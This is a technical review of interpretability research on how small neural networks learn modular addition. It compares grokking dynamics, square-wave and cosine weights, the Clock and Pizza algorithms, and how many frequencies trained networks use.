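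The evidence for square waves has to come from the weights themselves. An ideal square wave of frequency k also contains waves at 3k and 5k, with a third and a fifth of the main wave's height. In the wide trained networks, these components reach 0.22 and 0.07 of the main one, while other multiples of k stay at 0.04 to 0.06. The weights clearly differ from pure cosines, but their corners are rounder than an ideal square wave's.

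The paper's significance test is weaker evidence than its tiny p-values suggest. It compares high-scoring and low-scoring neurons by how much better a square wave fits them than a cosine does. A significant difference between the groups doesn't show that the square wave fits the high-scoring neurons better than the cosine does. The cosine's height was also chosen to match the ideal square wave rather than the weights.

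The two papers' findings may differ only in degree. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, training adds small components at frequencies 3k and 5k to the input weights of a ReLU neuron of frequency k. These are the components that flatten a cosine's peaks.

The set-ups differ in many ways that could affect the degree. One has 512 neurons for 11 frequencies (about 47 per frequency), and the other has 256 for 48 (about five). One uses shared input weights and every pair, and the other uses separate weights and 30% of the pairs. The learning rates differ tenfold. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* varied two of these conditions separately. With p fixed at 97, wider networks had input weights closer to square waves, so having more neurons per frequency is unlikely to explain the cosines in the other paper. With the width fixed at 256, the square waves looked much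 the same for moduli from 61 to 149, but the paper did not test any as small as 23. The effect of the remaining differences is unclear, so neither waveform can be treated as the standard outcome for ReLU.

### What changes during grokking

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* divides grokking into three stages, based on another run modulo 23 with 75% of the pairs used for training and strong weight decay. The first stage, memorisation, lasts about 2,200 steps. The network first memorises the pairs whose mirror image is also in the training set, such as (3, 4) and (4, 3). Meanwhile, accuracy on the other training pairs drops to zero, and the network learns them afterwards.

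By the end of this stage test accuracy is already around 70%, but the network hasn't generalised. A network with shared input weights gives the same output for (3, 4) and (4, 3), so it gets a held-out pair right if it has memorised the reversed pair. About 72% of held-out pairs should have their reverse in the training set. The network fails completely on the other held-out pairs.

By the start of the second stage, one frequency has begun to stand out in each neuron, with a lot of noise at the others. During this stage, the wave at that frequency keeps growing while weight decay removes the rest, and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so small that weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights. They shrink, and test accuracy rises slowly towards 100%.

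Weight decay plays a large part in this account, but Gromov's networks grokked without it, so the clean-up can't always depend on weight decay. In his run with plain gradient descent, the weights started growing as grokking began. This fits the second stage, in which the total size of the weights also increases.

Whole neurons can also fall out of use during training. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) studied a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. When the network first fitted the training pairs, nearly all neurons in the first layer had outgoing weights of similar size. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the effective number in use had fallen to around 60–67% of the layer. When they gave every neuron's gradient the same length, about 254 of the 256 neurons stayed in use. The network still learned the same periodic computation, though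 its test accuracy was about two points lower, so losing neurons was not necessary for grokking in this network.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* applies its rebuilding test when training accuracy first reaches 99%, to measure how much of the solution exists before test accuracy rises. At that point the trained networks get 0% of unseen pairs right, while networks rebuilt from them with square-wave inputs get 85%. With the square activation, the rebuilt networks get 100%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there.

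The phrase "already there" needs some qualification. At that moment no ReLU neuron passes the periodicity threshold, and the average score is 2.57, within the range for random weights. The dominant frequencies of the three lists agree in 16% of neurons, compared with 0.04% expected by chance and roughly 95% at the end of training. If the rebuilt network keeps the heights and biases learned so far, its accuracy is 55% instead of 85%. So the early weights contain a real but weak signal, and the rebuilding procedure itself makes it much clearer by discarding the noise and making all the waves equally high. This is compatible with Gromov's observation that periodic weights had not formed when his networks first overfitted, since their inverse participation ratio was already rising slowly.

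In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) looked for hidden progress without assuming that the weights are waves. They trained 20 networks of 512 ReLU neurons on 80% of the pairs modulo 31. Before the runs began, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that period, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

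The loss can stay flat despite this much change because cross-entropy measures confidence as well as correctness. Here it stayed near 1.5 because the networks classified every training pair correctly but did not assign very high probability to the correct answers.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured how much of the variation in the hidden neurons' outputs depends only on a + b. The share rose from about 2% to 11.5% during this period. (Even Gromov's weights with the square activation would give only 40%, because squaring also produces other waves.) It rose mostly because other variation shrank. The total variation fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, while the part that depends on a + b grew by 22% to 31%.

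They also fitted a second set of output weights to the hidden neurons at intervals during training, using only the training pairs, and never put these weights into the network. With the refitted weights, accuracy on held-out pairs had passed 90% by update 6,500 in every run, while the networks themselves passed 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The hidden neurons could therefore support this level of accuracy at least 3,000 updates before the network reached it with its own output weights.

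It is unclear how common such plateaus are in ordinary training. The optimiser takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. The settings were also found by a search. In further runs modulo 47, 61 and 101, none of the 30 one-hidden-layer networks met a stricter version of the criterion. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that learning can continue on a plateau, but only for very large networks with specially constructed starting weights. For p = 101, one of their two theorems requires at least 515,302 hidden neurons.

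## Comparison with the transformer

The transformer behind problem 3.3 also adds numbers with cosine waves, but it uses far fewer frequencies than Gromov's network. Researchers have disagreed about whether attention changes the algorithm.

### The Clock algorithm

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 relies on five of the 56 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them, they concluded, the network goes through three steps:

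1. Its embedding table, which turns each number into a list of 128 values, supplies the cosine and sine of 2πka/p and of 2πkb/p. This places a and b on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. The output weights combine the results with the cosine and sine of 2πkc/p, which gives cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) for every candidate c.

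The logits are the sum of these waves over the five frequencies. Later papers call the algorithm Clock, because it adds angles as a clock adds hours. Its final wave is the same as the wanted wave in Gromov's construction. The two methods differ in the second step, which needs products of a cosine of a and a cosine of b.

The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Ten directions in the hidden neurons' outputs carry the key cosines and sines. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers.

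These tests are strong evidence about which frequencies matter and what the output looks like, but much weaker evidence about where the multiplication happens, a question later papers argued over.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, removed attention's ability to multiply. Attention normally calculates from the input how much weight each position gets. They fixed these weights at a constant, so the layer simply adds the two embeddings after the same linear transformation. Apart from a skip connection that also passes on the second number's embedding, this leaves a ReLU network with shared input weights. An "attention rate" interpolates between the two versions, with 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. (Yip and colleagues state this convention the other way round.)

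With constant attention and p = 59, the network learned what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle, and the average lies at

cos(πk(a − b)/p) · (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

All pairs with the same sum therefore have averages on one line through the centre, and the network has to work out which line. It does this by doubling the angle. Absolute values are enough for that, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The two algorithms' logits differ by one factor:

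Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is a weakness because it shrinks the logits when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still give weak logits. Using several frequencies helps, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

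To test the Pizza formula, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embedding at a time. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy overall and zero accuracy at particular values of a − b. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on a − b.

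As the attention rate rose, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks needing a higher rate to switch. The boundary isn't strict. "The Clock and the Pizza" also reports a Pizza network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, found after several tries. The paper's classification covers only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, about a third of the one-layer transformers.

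### What shared input weights change

The factor in a − b has nothing to do with transformers as such. It appears whenever a single-frequency neuron's input waves have equal height, because the summed input is then a wave in a + b multiplied by one in a − b. If the activation function is the square and φ_out = φ_a + φ_b, the part of the neuron's output that peaks at the right answer is

cos²(πk(a − b)/p + (φ_a − φ_b)/2) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

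With separate input weights, φ_a − φ_b varies from neuron to neuron. If it is evenly spread, the squared cosine averages to ½ over the neurons for every pair (a, b), so the average doesn't depend on a − b. With shared weights, φ_a − φ_b is zero in every neuron, so the average still depends on a − b, however many neurons there are.

ReLU works in much the same way, except that averaging over φ_a + φ_b gives 2/(3π) times an absolute cosine instead of the squared cosine. With separate weights, the absolute cosine averages to 2/π, and multiplying this by 2/(3π) gives the 4/(3π²) that Wang and colleagues derived. Gromov's design thus gives logits of the Clock form without attention.

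Zhong and colleagues' smaller experiments fit this. When they joined the two embeddings end to end, which amounts to separate weights, the correct logits generally depended little on a − b. But when they gave a and b separate embedding tables and still added the embeddings, the networks behaved much like those with a single table, even though each neuron then has different weights for a and b. In transformers with two tables, they found that the circles for a and b were often aligned. If both circles lie in the same plane, turning one relative to the other changes φ_a − φ_b equally in every neuron. This moves the weak spot to a different value of a − b without averaging it out, and one of their networks shows such a shift. Variation in φ_a − φ_b among neurons of the same frequency removes the weakness, and separate weights allow this variation but don't guarantee it.

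The surviving factor also explains the false peaks that shared weights produce at 2a and 2b. Since cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x, the constant term preserves the wanted wave, and the cos 2x term turns it into waves in 2a − c and 2b − c. For p = 23, a = 3 and b = 10, with every frequency present, Proposition 4.2 of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives these logits, up to a common scale. The last column gives the same calculation for separate weights of equal height whose unwanted waves cancel completely.

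| Candidate answer | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 10.5 | 11 |
| 6 and 20 | 4.75 | −0.5 |
| Any other | −1 | −0.5 |

The correct answer leads by 5.75 with shared weights and by 11.5 with separate ones. Training can compensate for the smaller lead by making the weights larger, which widens every gap until the network assigns almost all the probability to 13.

With all 11 frequencies, the logit for the correct answer is 10.5 whenever a and b differ, so the weakness appears only as false peaks. A transformer with three or four frequencies has too few to average out the differences between pairs, so its logit for the correct answer varies with a − b.

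### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues ran the network on every input to check that its hidden layer doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues wanted to explain how hundreds of ReLU neurons double the angle. Their main network is a constant-attention transformer with p = 59 and four key frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. Within each frequency, a neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase φ, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

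They sort the neurons of one frequency by phase and draw each as a rectangle. The size of the neuron's weights sets the width, and its activation times its output wave sets the height. The total area approximates an integral over all phases. Leaving out the factor in a − b, and writing s for πk(a + b)/p and t for 2πkc/p, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t), with φ running from −π to π

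The right-hand side is the wanted wave, because 2s − t = 2πk(a + b − c)/p. To derive the ⅔, substitute θ = s + φ. ReLU is zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2, so the integral becomes that of cos θ · cos(2θ + t − 2s) over this range. Expanding the second cosine gives a term with sin 2θ, which cancels by symmetry, and a term with cos 2θ. What remains is cos(2s − t) times

∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos 3θ) dθ = ½ (2 − ⅔) = ⅔

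If the factor that depends on a − b is negative, the neurons' inputs change sign. Shifting every φ by half a turn has the same effect and leaves the integral unchanged, so only the factor's absolute value matters, as in the Pizza formula.

The sum of the rectangles differs from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. Yip and colleagues also prove an upper bound on this error, between 48% and 70% depending on the frequency. They calculate it from the weights, in time proportional to the number of neurons plus p, without trying all 3,481 pairs. Any bound below 100% is better than approximating the sum as zero, so the integral does capture something that holds for every input. But the bound is more than ten times the real error, and it covers only the absolute-value half of ReLU, so it doesn't prove that the whole network adds correctly.

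The account applies to many networks but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, excluding neurons dominated by a constant. The errors were below 10% in 82% of the frequency groups in those 100 networks.

One result was puzzling. The logits of the main network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with 98% of the variance explained against 86%. When Yip and colleagues counted only the absolute-value half of ReLU, the order reversed, with 99% for Pizza and 85% for Clock. The other half, which is linear, carries a weaker second wave that most neurons have at frequency 2k, with phase 2φ + π. In the logits, this wave contributes a negative multiple of

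cos(2πk(2a − c)/p) + cos(2πk(2b − c)/p)

These waves produce the false peaks at 2a and 2b, so the network partly subtracts them. The same term raises the correct logit for nearly opposite pairs, where Pizza is weakest.

Zhong and colleagues saw the matching extra circles in their embeddings, but removing the circles lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Their test kept one circle at a time, which also discards the correction. This would explain why Pizza fitted so well. The formula that best fits a network's complete logits therefore doesn't reliably show how its neurons work.

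### How many frequencies

The transformers above use three to five main frequencies, whereas Gromov's construction uses all of them. Attention does not explain this difference, because networks without attention also show it. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained such networks for moduli from 59 to 66. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks learned about p/2 frequencies, which is nearly all of them. Adding either a learned embedding or another hidden layer reduced the number to a handful.

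A handful is enough to give the right answer a clear lead. McCracken and colleagues model the logit for c as the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over m randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the correct logit leads all others by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Six frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance of a lead above a quarter of m when p = 59, and thirteen are enough when p = 10,007. The number needed grows with the logarithm of p, as did the number of frequencies in their trained networks with learned embeddings.

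This shows that a network can work with few frequencies, but not why one-hot networks use nearly all of them. Morwani and colleagues proved that using every frequency is optimal for a one-hot network with the square activation, but only under a special norm. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Weight decay may play a part. A learned embedding replaces one input matrix with a product of two, and weight decay shrinks both, which tends to favour products built from few independent patterns. Each frequency needs two such patterns, a cosine and a sine. This is a conjecture, and it would not by itself explain the effect of extra layers.

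### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Under the ordinary theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets share only one number.

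Because a prime modulus has no nontrivial factors, McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for frequency k. A neuron responds when the answer is in its set, and sets from several frequencies together identify one answer. In networks with one to four layers, they could usually replace the first-layer neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. With the composite modulus 66, networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

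The analogy is loose, although the common pattern is real. A cosine is positive on about half the circle, so a neuron's group can contain around half of all the numbers, whereas the coset for a remainder modulo 7 contains 13 of 91 numbers. The network also adds up graded scores instead of intersecting sets, and one-hot networks use many more frequencies than the algorithm needs.

McCracken and colleagues compare the differences between networks to different ways of programming the same search procedure. This comparison leaves out details that determine which pairs a circuit handles poorly. For example, a Pizza circle handles opposite pairs poorly, unlike a group of neurons with well-spread phase differences. Their account also doesn't establish how many neurons each frequency needs.

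*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a December 2025 study with some of the same authors, compares the circuits in more detail. It groups the hidden neurons by frequency and examines each neuron's summed input for every pair of numbers. In the shared-weight network and both kinds of transformer, two dimensions account for more than 99% of the variation, and the pairs form a disc. In the separate-weight network, four dimensions are equally important, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

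The phases determine the number of dimensions. If φ_a = φ_b in every neuron, all the summed inputs are combinations of two quantities, cos(2πka/p) + cos(2πkb/p) and the same sum with sines. If the phase differences vary, the summed inputs depend on the four cosines and sines separately. Across hundreds of trained networks, neurons in the first three designs usually responded most strongly near a = b, as expected if the phases are equal, but neurons in the separate-weight network did not.

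The study concludes that Clock, meaning a circuit where attention adds the angles before the MLP, does not arise naturally. The theorem alone can't establish this, because it assumes that each summed input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which rules out Clock from the start. The measured discs are better evidence, especially since they include measurements from a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

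The two transformers still differ. If attention only added the embeddings, a small change to the embedding of a would affect the logits in the same way as an equal change to the embedding of b. Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity of these two effects, where 1 means they point in the same direction. It was 0.99 under constant attention and 0.33 under ordinary attention, so ordinary attention does something that the disc leaves out. Nanda and colleagues' ablation results also remain valid, because they concern the frequencies and the output and don't depend on attention doing the multiplying.

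The transformer in *Assign and Add* also has ordinary attention, and its attention and MLP have clearly separate roles. It adds numbers modulo 59, but must first look up some of them, as in "b = 17, b + 19". Attention finds the two numbers and passes the sum of their transformed embeddings to the MLP, which does the addition. Isolated from the rest of the network, the MLP gets 99.94% of all pairs right.

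The hidden neuron that matches Gromov's formula is in this MLP. Both numbers reach it through the same transformation, so its two input phases should be equal, as in the shared-weight case of his formula. The paper analyses a single training run in detail, and its task uses attention for a separate purpose, so attention may contribute more to the addition in Nanda's simpler transformer.
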